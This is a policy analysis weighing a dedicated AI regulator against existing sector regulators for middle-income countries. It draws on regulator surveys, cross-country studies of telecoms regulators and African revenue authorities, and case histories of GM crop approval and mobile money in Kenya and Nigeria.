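In a 2024 survey of 118 British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, often because another company had built it. A bank in a middle-income country that rents a foreign provider's model is likely to understand it no better.

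### How far to trust the answers

Survey respondents have reasons to misstate their own skills. A regulator that wants a bigger budget may stress what it lacks, while one that fears losing work to a new AI agency may stress how ready it is. Firms have a more obvious incentive, because the authorities that supervise them ran the Indian and South African surveys. This makes the Indian figures on monitoring more believable, since more than four in five firms did not claim to keep logs and run audits even though they had good reason to tell their supervisor that they did.

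Surveys probably undercount the firms that use AI. South Africa's conduct authority notes that firms may use AI without realising it, because a supplier has built it into ordinary software or because staff use chatbots without permission. Regulators outside Africa, many of which are working on advanced uses of AI, ranked inaccurate output among their top five risks. The African authorities did not, perhaps simply because they have less experience with AI.

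Agreement between the surveys is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same people worked on them. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance lists Hlophe, who co-wrote the South African report, and Boeddu, who co-led the World Bank study, as contributors to its own survey. South Africa's conduct authority was also one of the 27 authorities that answered the World Bank's survey.

Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. Boeddu and colleagues say in one place that a third of authorities have issued rules or guidance on AI, and in another that about a third are issuing them or plan to. The Indian report says that 85% of the firms in its second survey, or 68 firms, wanted a regulatory framework, but 68 of 76 would be 89%. In the South African report, the share of AI users with no method for explaining their systems' decisions is 21% in the text and 34% in the chart.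 These discrepancies don't change the broad result, but they are a reason not to read much into differences of a few points.

The South African answers are also two years old, and firms have adopted generative AI quickly since then. The finding that few firms used AI is probably more out of date than the finding that they could not hire enough skilled people.

A government assessing whether its regulators are ready can avoid many of these problems by asking them for facts instead of opinions. It could ask each regulator how many of its staff have ever tested an AI system, whether it keeps a list of the models its licensed firms rely on, and when an inspector last asked a firm for an AI audit log. Even a weak regulator can answer these questions, and the government can check the answers.

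## Cross-country statistics on new agencies in telecoms and tax

A government could use facts like these to judge how ready its regulators are, but not whether a new agency would do better. AI agencies are too few and too young to compare their results with those of countries that have none. Telecoms and tax agencies have a longer record. Since the late 1980s, dozens of poorer countries have set up a separate telecoms regulator or moved tax collection out of the finance ministry, while others left the work where it was. Economists have compared the results over many years.

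### What a telecoms regulator added

In the 1980s a state monopoly ran the telephones in most developing countries, usually badly. Advisers recommended selling the state company, letting in competitors and creating a regulator outside the ministry. Countries took these steps in different years and combinations, so researchers can try to estimate the effect of each.

Wallsten (1999), in *An Empirical Analysis of Competition, Privatization, and Regulation*, followed 30 African and Latin American countries from 1984 to 1997. The main outcome was fixed telephone lines per 100 people, which averaged 4.45. Wallsten compared each country with itself over time, removed trends common to all countries, and controlled for income, population, aid and the risk that the government would seize investors' property. A regulator counted as separate if no ministry directly controlled it.

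Adding up Wallsten's estimates gives the changes below, compared with a country that had a state-owned telephone company, no separate regulator and no mobile competitors:

| Situation | Fixed lines per 100 people | Payphones per million people |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned company, separate regulator | +0.03 | −141 |
| Private company, no separate regulator | −1.45 | −220 |
| Private company, separate regulator | −0.18 | +507 |

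A separate regulator made no detectable difference to the number of lines while the state still owned the company, and the fall in payphones in the first row is statistically weak. Selling the company without a regulator went with a loss of 1.45 lines per 100 people, about a third of the average. Where there was a regulator, most of that loss disappeared. (Wallsten puts the payphone gain in the last row at almost 650, a sum that leaves out the −141 in the first.)

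Competition helped more consistently. Each mobile company that the old monopoly did not own was associated with about 0.2 more fixed lines per 100 people and local calls about a cent cheaper, when the average call cost seven cents. Having a regulator did not measurably change either effect. The journal version, *An Econometric Analysis of Telecom Competition, Privatization, and Regulation* (Wallsten, 2001), likewise reports better performance where countries combined privatisation with an independent regulator.

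*An assessment of telecommunications reform in developing countries* (Fink, Mattoo and Rathindran, 2002) covers 86 countries from 1985 to 1999. Countries had 8% more fixed lines and 21% higher productivity in years when they had privatisation, competition and an independent regulator than in years of partial or no reform. Countries that let competitors in after privatising ended up with fewer lines than those that did both at the same time.

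These gains were fairly small next to the general trend. Over the same period, technology and other outside factors raised lines per person by 5% a year and productivity by 9% a year, so the combined effect of the reforms equalled about a year and a half of ordinary growth in lines and a little over two years of growth in productivity. The estimate covers all the reforms together, so it does not show how much of the 8% gain in lines came from the regulator.

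The pattern was similar in electricity. Across 51 developing countries between 1985 and 2000, an independent regulator on its own had no statistically significant effect on power generation. Regulators seem to have been most useful where there was a powerful private company to restrain. A few powerful private companies supply the leading general-purpose AI models, which is a reason to regulate them, but the regulator could be an existing body.

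### Independent on paper, independent in practice

Wallsten's measure records only whether a separate regulator existed. Gutiérrez (2003), in *The Effect of Endogenous Regulation on Telecommunications Expansion and Efficiency*, used an index of how well each country had set up its regulation to study 22 Latin American countries from 1980 to 1997. Countries with better regulatory governance had larger and more efficient networks. Competition and the sale of state companies also helped, and a country's past performance had a strong separate effect.

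An index based on laws can still mislead, because a fixed term in the statute means little if a president replaces the head of the regulator after every election. *The measurement of the independence of telecommunications regulatory agencies* (Montoya and Trillas, 2007) addresses this problem for Latin America and the Caribbean. The later indices in *The degree of commitment to regulator independence* combine legal independence with independence in practice for 23 countries between 1990 and 2004. They show that independence has a positive effect on telecoms performance, which purely legal indices appear to understate.

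In *Commitment and Regulatory Independence in Practice in Latin American and Caribbean Countries*, Trillas and Montoya (2011) explain that when a regulator is legally independent, investors no longer have to trust the government to keep prices fair, but they do have to trust it to leave the regulator alone.

Governments often haven't kept new regulators in their original form. *The Role of Competition in Institutional Reform of Telecommunications* reports that India's telecoms regulator reached a stalemate with the state-owned telephone company, and that the government reorganized it into two bodies in early 2000, less than three years after it started. Mexico abolished its autonomous regulator, the Federal Telecommunications Institute, in 2025. The consultancy Access Partnership reports that the commission that replaced it has five commissioners instead of seven and no longer handles competition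 cases. A study that records only the year a regulator opened would miss both changes.

Asking regulators how independent they are is not a reliable way to measure their independence. Estache, Goicoechea and Manacorda note that independence is largely subjective and that regulators may have reasons to overstate their own. A ministry assessing a proposed AI agency would learn more by checking whether the government has let the heads of existing regulators finish their terms.

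### Why good governments confuse the comparison

Better-governed countries may be more likely to create agencies. An unusually capable telecoms minister, for example, might replace the state company's managers, pay its suppliers on time and set up a regulator in the same year. If telephone lines then spread quickly, a researcher who knew only the date the regulator opened would credit the regulator with the whole improvement.

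Wallsten compared each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of differences that never change, such as geography or a long tradition of honest administration. This method does not remove the effect of other changes that happen when the agency is created. Wallsten accepts this and suggests reading the regulator variable more as a sign that a country was willing to reform than as the effect of the regulator.

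The bias can also run the other way, because governments often reform when things are going badly. In Wallsten's data, passing a telecoms reform law was associated with about one fewer line per 100 people. The laws probably did no harm, and Wallsten attributes the association to governments passing them in response to poor service.

One remedy is to use an instrument, meaning something that makes an agency more likely but has no other effect on the outcome. Trillas and Montoya (2013), in *Independent regulators*, used instruments and measured how independent regulators were in practice, and still found that independence increased the spread of telephone networks. The effect was modest, and they describe their instruments as "far from perfect". Most of the telecoms studies find that a separate regulator helps, but the more carefully researchers allow for differences between countries, the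 smaller the effect they can attribute to the agency.

### Revenue authorities in Africa

Tax is a better test of reorganisation, because the task stays the same and mainly the organisation changes. A semi-autonomous revenue authority collects taxes and customs duties outside the finance ministry. It can usually pay more than the civil service, dismiss staff more easily and work with less interference from ministers. Uganda set up the first in sub-Saharan Africa in 1991, and by 2021, 23 countries in the region, including Uganda, had set one up (Jeppesen 2022, *Semi-Successful?*).

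*Tax Innovations and Public Revenues in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Ahlerup, Baskaran and Bigsten, 2015) covers 47 countries from 1980 to 2010. New tax authorities raised revenue in the short and medium run, by about 1.5% of GDP in the first two years, but the gain faded.

Dom (2018), in *Semi-Autonomous Revenue Authorities in Sub-Saharan Africa*, examined 46 countries from 1980 to 2015, 21 of which created an authority, and found a reason to doubt even the early gain. On average, tax revenue in those 21 countries dipped about four years before the authority opened. A revenue crisis probably gave donors and reformers the chance to push for an authority, which then took several years to set up.

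Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country normally collects 15% of GDP in tax. A fall in export prices cuts this to 13%, the government creates a revenue authority, and export prices recover. Revenue returns to 15%, as it would have without the authority. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute some of the recovery to the authority.

Dom first repeated the usual method and found a revenue gain of about 9%. Dom then added the previous year's revenue to the calculation to compare countries with similar recent histories. The estimated gain fell to 1.1%, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

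The drop is less dramatic than it looks, however, because in Dom's second model about 78% of any change in revenue carries over into the following year. A first-year gain of 1.1% would therefore build up to about 5% in the long run, with a margin of error from a loss of roughly a tenth to a gain of more than a fifth. For a country that collects 14.5% of GDP, the average in Dom's data, a 5% gain would be worth about 0.7% of GDP, far more than the authority would probably cost. Another of Dom's methods, which lets the effect differ between countries, implies a long-run gain nearer 1%. The evidence is consistent with no effect or a modest one, and it gives little support to the large early gains in the older work.

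Dom also used the source of a country's aid as an instrument for whether it has a revenue authority. Britain has promoted these authorities while France has preferred centralised administration, so countries that receive more of their aid from Britain are more likely to have one. The estimated effect is a fall in revenue of about 6%, with a margin of error of some 35 percentage points either way. That range includes both large gains and large losses, so the result adds little to the debate.

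Jeppesen (2021), in *What we hoped for and what we achieved*, examined 48 countries from 1980 to 2016 and also found no effect on total tax revenue. But Jeppesen did find a gain of about 7% in direct taxes, such as income tax, after allowing for past revenue. This gain can disappear in the total because direct taxes bring in less than indirect taxes in the region and governments have been cutting trade taxes.

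Jeppesen concludes that the gain in direct tax lasts two years, or five if natural resource revenue is included. The estimates hardly change with time, though:

| Years since the authority opened | Total tax | Direct tax |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | +4.2% | +7.7% |
| 3–5 | +1.9% | +5.9% |
| 6–10 | +2.9% | +7.9% |
| More than 10 | −0.8% | +6.8% |

These figures exclude natural resource revenue. The four direct tax estimates are close together, but only the first and third are statistically significant at the usual level. The gain in total tax, however, shrinks, and none of those estimates is significant.

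Direct taxes may be the most useful part of this evidence for AI. Many tax specialists consider them harder to collect than duties at a port, because officials have to find out what people and firms earn. If a body gains an advantage from being able to pay more and choose its own staff, that advantage should be clearest in skilled work, which includes testing AI models. Dom found a similar gain in direct tax with one method but not with another.

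### Why a gain might fade

A gain that fades may be a recovery that would have happened anyway, but politics could also explain it. Jeppesen cites earlier research in Uganda, where the authority's autonomy quickly declined as politicians took more interest in it. Tanzania's authority inherited corrupt staff from the department it replaced. Both countries collected less than Jeppesen's model predicted, while Kenya and South Africa, whose authorities had relatively high autonomy, collected more. Four countries are weak evidence, particularly since the more industrialised ones tended to do better, as Jeppesen points out.

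Jeppesen also measured how much autonomy each authority's founding law gave it and found that this did not explain tax performance. Purely legal indices were a poor guide in the telecoms research too.

Autonomy in law can also end. Ethiopia abolished its revenue authority in 2018 and created a ministry of revenue instead.

The authorities in Jeppesen's list opened, on average, just over a year after parliament passed the law. Seven of the 23 opened in the same year as the law, while The Gambia and Eswatini took three years and Namibia four. These authorities could take over tax officials who already knew the work. An AI agency would have no existing department of experienced inspectors to absorb, so it would probably need longer before it could do much.

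### One regulator for several utilities

The telecoms and tax studies provide little evidence on whether regulators should pool their staff. Multi-sector utility regulators are the closest example of pooling. Jamaica's Office of Utilities Regulation, established in 1995, covers electricity, telecoms and water. The Rwanda Utilities Regulatory Authority, established in 2001, covers those sectors and transport. Both countries are small, so the staffing argument for pooling applies strongly to them.

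Rwanda's arrangement would help with the dispatch system in the faulty-update case. Unlike most road regulators, the organisation that licenses Rwanda's bus companies also employs people who understand communications networks, so an inspector with a puzzling brake report could ask a colleague instead of writing to another ministry.

The statistical evidence on pooling several sectors under one regulator is thin. Wallsten's sample includes Jamaica, but the data end in 1997, two years after Jamaica founded its regulator, and the method does not distinguish a multi-sector regulator from a telecoms regulator. Governments tend to choose pooled regulators because their countries are small or short of experts, so comparing Jamaica with Brazil would mix the effect of size with the effect of pooling.

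Pooling utility regulators also leaves out many of the sectors that matter for AI. *Institutional Reforms to Integrate Regulation and Competition Policy* (Trillas and Xifré, 2016) describes how Spain merged its competition authority with nearly all its sector regulators in 2013 but kept the financial regulator separate. Neither Jamaica's office nor Rwanda's supervises banks or approves medical devices, so an AI team in either would still depend on other regulators for those cases. The experience of these bodies suggests that experts can serve several related industries, but electricity, water and telephone companies have more in common with one another than banks do with clinics.

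### What a licence gives a telecoms regulator

Even if a separate regulator improved telephone services, the result may not carry over to AI, because the new telecoms regulators had powers over their main companies that an AI agency would lack:

| | Telephone company | Foreign model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to start | Needs a licence, and radio spectrum for mobile service | May need none, since customers can sign up online |
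| Property in the country | Masts, cables and exchanges | Possibly none |
| If the state withdraws permission | Service stops, and the company loses its investment | The state must block the service, and downloaded models keep working |
| Paying for the regulator | Licence fees | No fee unless a new law creates one |
| Measuring results | Lines, prices and coverage | No agreed measure |

A regulator that issues licences can set conditions before a company earns anything, and it knows exactly whom to inspect. Masts and cables make it costly for the company to leave, and the regulator can seize them if the company doesn't pay a fine. Mobile money was closer to this case, since licensed telephone companies ran many of the services.

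A foreign provider that builds a data centre also has valuable property in the country that the state could seize. In most middle-income countries, though, an AI agency would start with no licence to withdraw and no assets to seize. It could ask a provider for its test results, but might be unable to penalise a refusal.

An independent regulator does less to encourage investment when a provider owns no property in the country. Telephone companies feared that a government would let them build a network and then force prices down or seize it. A trustworthy regulator reduced that fear and encouraged them to invest. In Wallsten's data, each one-point improvement on a ten-point scale of expropriation risk was associated with about 0.2 more telephone lines per 100 people. An AI provider that has built nothing in the country has no such fear, so an independent AI agency would mainly reassure local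 firms and would not persuade the provider to supply more or better models.

The telecoms and tax studies also compare a separate body with a ministry, whereas the alternative to an AI agency is usually a group of existing regulators. Some of these, like many central banks, are already fairly independent of ministers. Before the telecoms reforms, the same ministry often ran the telephone company and set its prices, a clear conflict of interest. A country that moved AI oversight from its central bank to a new agency would gain much less independence than one that took telephone regulation away from the telecoms ministry, and it might even lose some independence.

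For overseeing how AI is used, existing sector regulators look more like the successful telecoms regulators than a new AI agency would, because the firms they license have buildings and staff in the country and can't easily leave.

To oversee the models themselves, a government could try to create the missing licence by requiring foreign providers to register, name a local representative and pay a fee, and by forbidding licensed firms to buy from providers that don't. Providers would then need permission for part of their business, and the fee could pay for a few specialists. This might work in a country with many large customers. In a small one, providers could decline to register, and local banks and clinics would lose access to the best models while people kept using them through ordinary websites.

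The telecoms regulator could more easily start with the mobile companies it licenses. If one of them includes a foreign AI assistant in its phone packages, the regulator can attach conditions to the company's licence, such as reporting changes of model and keeping a human complaints line open, without having to reach the AI provider.

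## Case histories of biotechnology and mobile money

Genetically modified (GM) crops and mobile money, like general-purpose AI, cut across the work of several existing regulators. GM crops, plants into which scientists have inserted a gene, concern farming, food, environment and trade officials. Mobile money, which lets people store and send money by phone without a bank account, involves both the central bank and the telecoms regulator. Case histories are worse than statistics at isolating the effect of a dedicated agency, but they show who made each decision, how long it took and who overruled whom.

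### One American crop, three agencies

In June 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided genetically modified products among existing agencies. The Department of Agriculture would check whether a plant could harm other plants, the Environmental Protection Agency would handle plants that make their own pesticide, and the Food and Drug Administration would handle food. The Reagan administration saw no need for a new law or agency because it thought the risk depended on the product rather than how it was made. Regulating AI according to how it is used rests on much the same idea.

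The framework worked less well when one agency's decision depended on people another agency supervised. In 1998 the EPA approved an insect-resistant maize called StarLink for animal feed only, because its protein might cause allergies in people. Grain traders mixed it with other maize, and in 2000 campaigners found traces in taco shells. Manufacturers recalled about 300 food products.

Stretching old laws also left gaps. The Department of Agriculture relied on its powers over plant pests, which covered most early GM crops because developers used a plant-infecting bacterium to insert the new gene. Scotts, a lawn-care company, then made a herbicide-tolerant grass without using any plant-pest material, and in 2011 the department concluded that it had no power to regulate the grass. A company that sells a triage tool without stating a medical purpose could avoid health regulation in much the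 same way.

### Argentina and Brazil: who has the last word

Argentina also kept its existing authorities, but in 1991 it added CONABIA, an expert commission that advises the agriculture secretary and includes members from public research bodies and industry. Vicien, then an official in the agriculture secretariat, explains that Argentina fitted its GM rules into the system that already governed the release of farm products.

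The secretary receives three opinions on each crop. CONABIA assesses environmental risk, the food safety service SENASA assesses risk to people and animals, and the ministry's markets office judges whether planting the crop would harm exports. In 2015 a GM sugarcane passed both safety assessments but failed the market one. The government approved a drought-tolerant wheat in 2020 on condition that Brazil, the main buyer of Argentine wheat, agreed to import it, and lifted the condition in 2022.

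Argentina approved its first GM crop, a herbicide-tolerant soybean, in 1996, the year American farmers first planted it. *Argentina Accelerates Approval Process for Biotech Crops* (2013), published by ISAAA, an organisation that promotes these crops, reports 13 approvals in 20 years, then 15 in three years as the government streamlined the process. Officials are still trying to speed up approvals, according to *Argentina revamps GMO rules to speed biotech approvals amid rising global competition* (Bueno, 2026).

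Critics say that the seed industry captured the commission. According to GRAIN, a campaign group that opposes GM crops, 26 of the commission's 34 members worked for seed companies or had conflicts of interest. That count is hard to interpret because it combines company employees with scientists whom GRAIN considers compromised. Upside Down World's *Over Half the Experts in Argentine GMO Regulatory Body Have Conflicts* reports that a Monsanto regulatory director sat on the commission and publicly welcomed its approval of a Monsanto soybean. An AI commission without its own staff would face the same risk, because many of the people who can test AI models work for companies that sell them.

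Brazil had similar experts but did not settle how much authority their decisions had. A 1995 law set up a national biosafety commission, CTNBio, which in 1998 approved the same Monsanto soybean without asking for an environmental impact study. Idec, a consumer group, sued the government and Monsanto. According to Amâncio and Teixeira's *Legislação de Biossegurança no Brasil*, each side could cite a law. Environmental agencies had always decided which activities needed an impact study, and in 1997 the national environment council had put the release of GM species on its list of potentially polluting activities. CTNBio's supporters replied that the biosafety law was newer and more specific.

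While the courts considered the case, farmers in the south planted soybeans smuggled from Argentina. By the 2004/05 season, GM varieties covered an estimated 15–20% of Brazil's soybean area. In 2003 a new government, faced with a crop already in the ground, legalised its sale. A later decree let farmers plant GM seed only if they already had some, and barred them from selling it outside the state of Rio Grande do Sul, according to Just Food's *Brazil's GM soybean ruling comes under fire*. The country's chief prosecutor, the Green Party and a farm workers' confederation challenged the government's decrees in court.

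A 2005 law ended most of the dispute in Brazil by making the safety decisions of CTNBio, the national biosafety commission, binding on every other agency. Only CTNBio now decides whether a crop needs environmental licensing. The commission has 27 members, all with doctorates, and needs 14 votes to approve anything. A council of 11 ministers can take over a decision on commercial use, for example when a registration agency appeals against it. The agriculture, health and environment ministries still register products and inspect farms. The law resolved seven years of what Amâncio and Teixeira call "regulatory chaos" by specifying whose decision was final, without creating a new inspectorate. However, Pelaez (2010), in *Pesquisadores de uma verdade experimental ainda não comprovada*, describes the conflicts under both laws as partly a fight over what counts as scientific knowledge.

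### India and Kenya: ministers against experts

India's 1989 rules gave the final decision on GM crops to a committee in the environment ministry and left much of the field inspection to the states. In 2001 the committee asked Mahyco, an Indian company developing Bt cotton with Monsanto, for another year of trials. Bt cotton carries a bacterial gene that makes the plant toxic to some caterpillars. A few months later, in October, the two companies' joint venture, rather than an inspector, alerted officials that farmers in Gujarat were growing roughly 10,000 hectares of another, unapproved version.

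The committee ordered the state to destroy the crop, but the cotton had survived a bad year for pests, and its growers wanted to keep it. Much of the harvest reached the market. In March 2002 the committee approved Mahyco's cotton.

The committee approved Bt brinjal, an aubergine with a similar gene, in October 2009 after years of trials, but the environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, suspended the approval in February 2010 after holding public meetings in seven cities. He cited the objections of state governments, public distrust and the lack of independent long-term tests. The government also changed "approval" to "appraisal" in the committee's name, which matched its reduced role. A bill to create a separate biotechnology authority reached parliament in 2013 and lapsed the next year when parliament's term ended. Bangladesh approved the same kind of brinjal in 2013.

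Kenya's Biosafety Act of 2009 created a separate regulator, the National Biosafety Authority, which had its own board and staff and had to decide on applications within 150 days. In November 2012 the cabinet banned imports of GM food, reportedly without consulting the authority, after a French study claimed that GM maize caused tumours in rats. The journal retracted the study a year later, but the ban lasted until October 2022, and lawsuits then delayed imports again.

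The authority kept reviewing field trials during the ban, and in 2019 the cabinet allowed farmers to plant Bt cotton. A dedicated agency may therefore have preserved some skills, but its legal independence did not stop politicians from blocking its main decisions.

| Country | Who assessed GM crops | Who could overrule them | Notable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Three existing agencies | Courts | None comparable |
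| Argentina | CONABIA and the food safety service | Agriculture secretary, on advice about exports | Wheat, 2020 to 2022 |
| Brazil | CTNBio | Courts, then a council of ministers from 2005 | Soybeans, 1998 to 2005 |
| India | Committee in the environment ministry | Environment minister | Brinjal, from 2010 |
| Kenya | Dedicated authority from 2009 | Cabinet | Food imports, 2012 to 2022 |

### Laws written with outside help

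Most poorer countries had no system for regulating GM crops in 2000, when governments agreed the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on moving living GM organisms across borders. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund for environmental projects, paid the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to help them write national biosafety frameworks. A framework usually included a policy, a draft law and a procedure for handling applications. This work is probably the closest precedent for donors helping dozens of countries write AI laws at the same time.

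In the *Terminal Evaluation Review form* by Watts (2017), GEF's evaluation office checked an assessment that Camillo Risoli and Julia Niggebrugge completed for UNEP in 2016. The programme cost GEF about $26 million, started in 2001 and ended in 2007, three years late. In the end 123 countries completed a framework. Risoli and Niggebrugge rated the quality of 37 of them and found 23 at least moderately satisfactory. They also estimated how far countries had got in putting their frameworks into practice:

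| Progress by about 2016 | Share of countries | Number, if the shares apply to all 123 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady progress, with better decisions | 25–30% | 31–37 |
| Some parts in place, such as a law or an authority, but not fully working | 40–50% | 49–62 |
| No significant steps | 25–30% | 31–37 |

About a decade after the programme ended, perhaps a third of the countries at most had a system clearly moving towards full operation. The middle group fits the pattern of isomorphic mimicry, in which institutions copy the form of working ones without the function. But some of those countries may have had nothing to regulate. Risoli and Niggebrugge note that many systems had yet to be proven on real applications, and a country where nobody applies to plant a GM crop has little reason to hire inspectors. That explanation would not apply to AI, which people already use widely.

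A lack of money explains part of the slow progress. Of the 37 countries in the sample, 11 had a regular budget for biosafety, eight had one to some extent, 13 had none and five did not reply. The programme spent between $100,000 and $200,000 on drafting in each country, but Risoli and Niggebrugge found no link between the amount and the quality of the framework. They blamed a design that gave very different countries much the same package. An earlier review by the GEF Independent Evaluation Office also concluded that the projects underestimated how complicated each country was.

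The programme also lowered its target from working systems to complete drafts. GEF paid separately for a few countries to put their drafts into effect. The UN Environment Evaluation Office's *Terminal evaluation of selected UNEP GEF biosafety implementation projects* covers fifteen of these later projects, which took about four years each. A government that accepts help with an AI law could ask the donor to pay for the first inspectors too, and to stay involved until those inspectors have decided some cases.

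### How Kenya let M-PESA start

Safaricom, Kenya's largest mobile company and an associate of Britain's Vodafone, first tested M-PESA as a way to repay small loans. It then redesigned the service so that workers in cities could send money to relatives in the countryside. *Enabling mobile money transfer* (2010) gives the clearest account of these events. The Alliance for Financial Inclusion, a network of central banks, produced this case study with help from the Central Bank of Kenya.

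Safaricom approached Kenya's central bank about M-PESA, its mobile money service, in August 2006. The central bank had just learned from a survey that only 19% of Kenyans used a bank, while more than half had access to a mobile phone. Staff from its supervision, legal, payments and research departments examined the proposal together. They asked whether M-PESA counted as banking, whether criminals could launder money through it and whether the technology was reliable.

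The most important question was whether M-PESA was banking, because only licensed banks could take deposits. In January 2007 the lawyer for Kenya's central bank concluded that it was not. Customers exchanged cash for electronic money of the same value, which stayed under their control. Safaricom, which ran the service, could not lend the cash or use it in its business, and paid no interest on it. All the cash went into a trust account at a commercial bank, which the central bank already regulated.

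The central bank therefore had no clear power to approve or forbid the service. At first it planned only to warn Safaricom that a future payments law would apply. Safaricom wanted more certainty because Vodafone had invested heavily. In February 2007 the acting governor issued a letter of no objection, which promised that the central bank would allow the launch if Safaricom protected customers against fraud and loss, guarded against money laundering, kept records for regulators and obeyed existing laws. M-PESA opened to the public in March, seven months after Safaricom first approached the central bank.

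*Enabling Mobile Money Policies in Kenya* (Muthiora 2015), a history from the mobile industry's trade association, describes the letter as a full set of safety and conduct rules. The Alliance for Financial Inclusion describes it as short, with basic conditions. Either way, much of the control came from the routine that followed. Safaricom sent the central bank monthly figures and consulted it before adding each new service. Customers could move no more than 35,000 shillings (about $450) in one transaction and 50,000 in a day, which limited the size of any single mistake.

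The telecoms regulator, the Communications Commission of Kenya, had licensed Safaricom and could have claimed authority over M-PESA. Instead, it treated M-PESA as an extra service allowed under the existing licence and left the financial details to the central bank. Muthiora says that the two regulators had worked together since before the launch, but a Kenyan newspaper reported in December 2008 that nobody knew which of them was in charge. The following month the Central Bank of Kenya (2009) declared that it did not regulate mobile phone companies and dealt with them only through the banks they used. Yet it was assessing a new service from the operator Zain, and Muthiora reports that it sent Safaricom's competitors the same kind of letter it had sent Safaricom.

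### The audit and the late law

By the end of 2008, M-PESA had about five million customers, more than all the banks combined. Banks complained that Safaricom was taking deposits without a licence and using agents, which banks could not do. In December the acting finance minister, John Michuki, told reporters that he did not know whether M-PESA would "end up well" and ordered the central bank to audit it.

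Seven weeks later Kenya's Ministry of Finance (2009) announced that M-PESA was safe. Customers moved about 17 billion shillings through the service in August 2008 but left an average of only 203 shillings (about $3) in their accounts, so few seemed to use it as a bank. That conclusion depends partly on which figure is emphasized, because 21% of users in a survey said they stored money there.

The audit was not very independent, because the central bank was checking its own decision and the main outside review of the technology came from Consult Hyperion, the consultancy that had developed the M-PESA software. Still, the central bank tightened its supervision afterwards, studying how long money stayed in accounts and asking Safaricom how it handled complaints. The political pressure seems to have improved oversight even though it came mostly from competitors.

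Kenya's parliament passed the National Payment System Act in 2011. According to RegAlert's *National Payment System Act (No 39 of 2011)* (2012), it lets the central bank issue directions, carry out inspections and resolve disputes. Detailed regulations followed in August 2014, by which time Kenya had more than 26 million mobile money accounts. For over seven years, the central bank had supervised mobile money mostly through letters. The temporary arrangement eventually became law, which is mild evidence that a government can start with existing regulators and fill the gaps later. However, Kenya drafted the bill before M-PESA caused a dispute and still took years to pass it.

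Two regulators can cooperate well and still miss a problem that is outside both their remits. In Kenya, neither of the two regulators dealt with Safaricom's market power at first. The Alliance for Financial Inclusion (2025) reports in a presentation on mobile money that Safaricom's agents could not work for competitors until Kenya's competition authority acted on complaints. The presentation contrasts this with Uganda, which left competition to its sector regulators. The mobile companies Airtel and Warid merged there, and prices rose. A competition authority might well have stopped the merger.

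### Nigeria: two regulators and one unpaid bill

Nigeria's central bank wrote rules for mobile money in 2009, two years after M-PESA began. According to *Regulating Innovation for Financial Inclusion* (Ezechukwu, 2021), the central bank licensed banks and other companies to run mobile money but barred mobile operators, which could only carry the messages. It argued that operators had no experience of financial rules and could endanger the financial system.

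Nigeria's central bank excluded telecom operators from mobile payments partly because they answered to another regulator, the Nigerian Communications Commission. PYMNTS's *Central Bank Of Nigeria Explains Telco mPayments Ban* reports an official's explanation that the bank lacked "direct control over them". Kenya's central bank had the same problem and solved it by controlling the trust account and writing a letter.

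By 2014 Nigeria had licensed 21 mobile money companies, but many of the non-banks among them could not afford the technology or the agents. A 2016 survey found that 98.7% of Nigerians had never registered for mobile money or used it. In 2018 the central bank changed its policy and let telecom operators apply for a limited banking licence through subsidiaries.

Ezechukwu blames the exclusion for much of the failure and cites a study by Evans and Pirchio of 22 countries. Mobile money grew explosively in eight of them, seven of which did not restrict who could offer it. In the eight countries where it failed to take off, regulation was strict, and seven required banks to take the lead. The sample is small, and the countries differed in other ways. In South Africa, one of the failures, far more people already had bank accounts than in Kenya. In Nigeria, several large operators shared the market,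 so none could have built a network as dominant as Safaricom's.

A separate dispute shows more directly what happens when two regulators protect different industries. Nigerians without a smartphone can bank through USSD, short codes that work on any mobile phone. In October 2019 operators planned to charge customers for using it. The central bank opposed the plan (Nwagbara, 2019), and two days later the Nigerian Communications Commission suspended the charges on the federal government's orders (Nigerian Communications Commission, 2019). Operators kept providing the service, and the banks ran up a bill they did not pay.

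In 2021 the regulators agreed on a flat fee of 6.98 naira per transaction, as ITWeb Africa's *Nigeria* reports, but most of the banks' USSD debt remained unpaid. The debt grew from 32 billion naira in 2019 to 250 billion in 2024, according to TheCable's *CBN, NCC direct banks, telcos to settle N250bn USSD debt*. In January 2025 the telecoms regulator threatened to cut off nine banks, according to Developing Telecoms' *NCC issues ultimatum to nine Nigerian banks on USSD debts*. The dispute eased in June 2025, when operators began taking the fee from customers' phone credit, as Condia (2025) reports. The operators had proposed something similar more than five years earlier.

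Either regulator could have settled the price quickly if it had supervised both the banks and the operators. A coordinating body could have brought the two regulators together, but they did meet and issue joint instructions, and the debt grew anyway. They lacked somebody who could order both industries to pay or to stop.

### What separated the successes from the failures

In the successful cases, officials knew who had final authority. Argentina's agriculture secretary made the final decision on GM crops, and Kenya's telecoms regulator let the central bank decide on M-PESA. Brazil took seven years to settle the question by law. None of these solutions required a dedicated agency, and Kenya's biosafety authority shows that a dedicated agency does not necessarily have final authority.

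Public support seems to have mattered at least as much. Ministers could suspend Bt brinjal because no farmer depended on it yet. M-PESA already had millions of customers when Michuki asked for an audit, and growers of illegal cotton and soybeans had crops they wanted to sell. This pattern rewards companies that launch before seeking approval. Millions of people in middle-income countries already use general-purpose AI, so governments may have little time to decide who will oversee it before they, like Brazil by 2003, find it too widely used to suspend easily.

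Kenya's central bank was also lucky. If M-PESA had collapsed in 2008 and its customers had lost their money, the letter of no objection would now look careless. Muthiora says Rwanda, Tanzania and, to a lesser extent, Uganda took a similar approach, and all three are among Evans and Pirchio's eight successes. Together they are better evidence than Kenya alone, though the three are Kenya's neighbours or near neighbours, with similar economies and in some cases the same operators.

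### How far the comparison with AI holds

An inspector can visit a farm or ask a payment company for its books, but a general-purpose model usually runs on its provider's computers in another country.

| | GM seed | Mobile money | General-purpose model on a foreign server |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an inspector can check | A leaf, with a test strip that takes minutes | Records, and the balance of the trust account | Answers to test questions |
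| Changes after approval | The inserted gene stays the same | The company asks before adding a service | The provider can change the model at any time |
| How people avoid the rules | They save or smuggle seed | With difficulty, since they need agents and accounts | They use an ordinary website |
| What the state can stop | Legal sales | The company's use of a local bank | Use by the firms it licenses |

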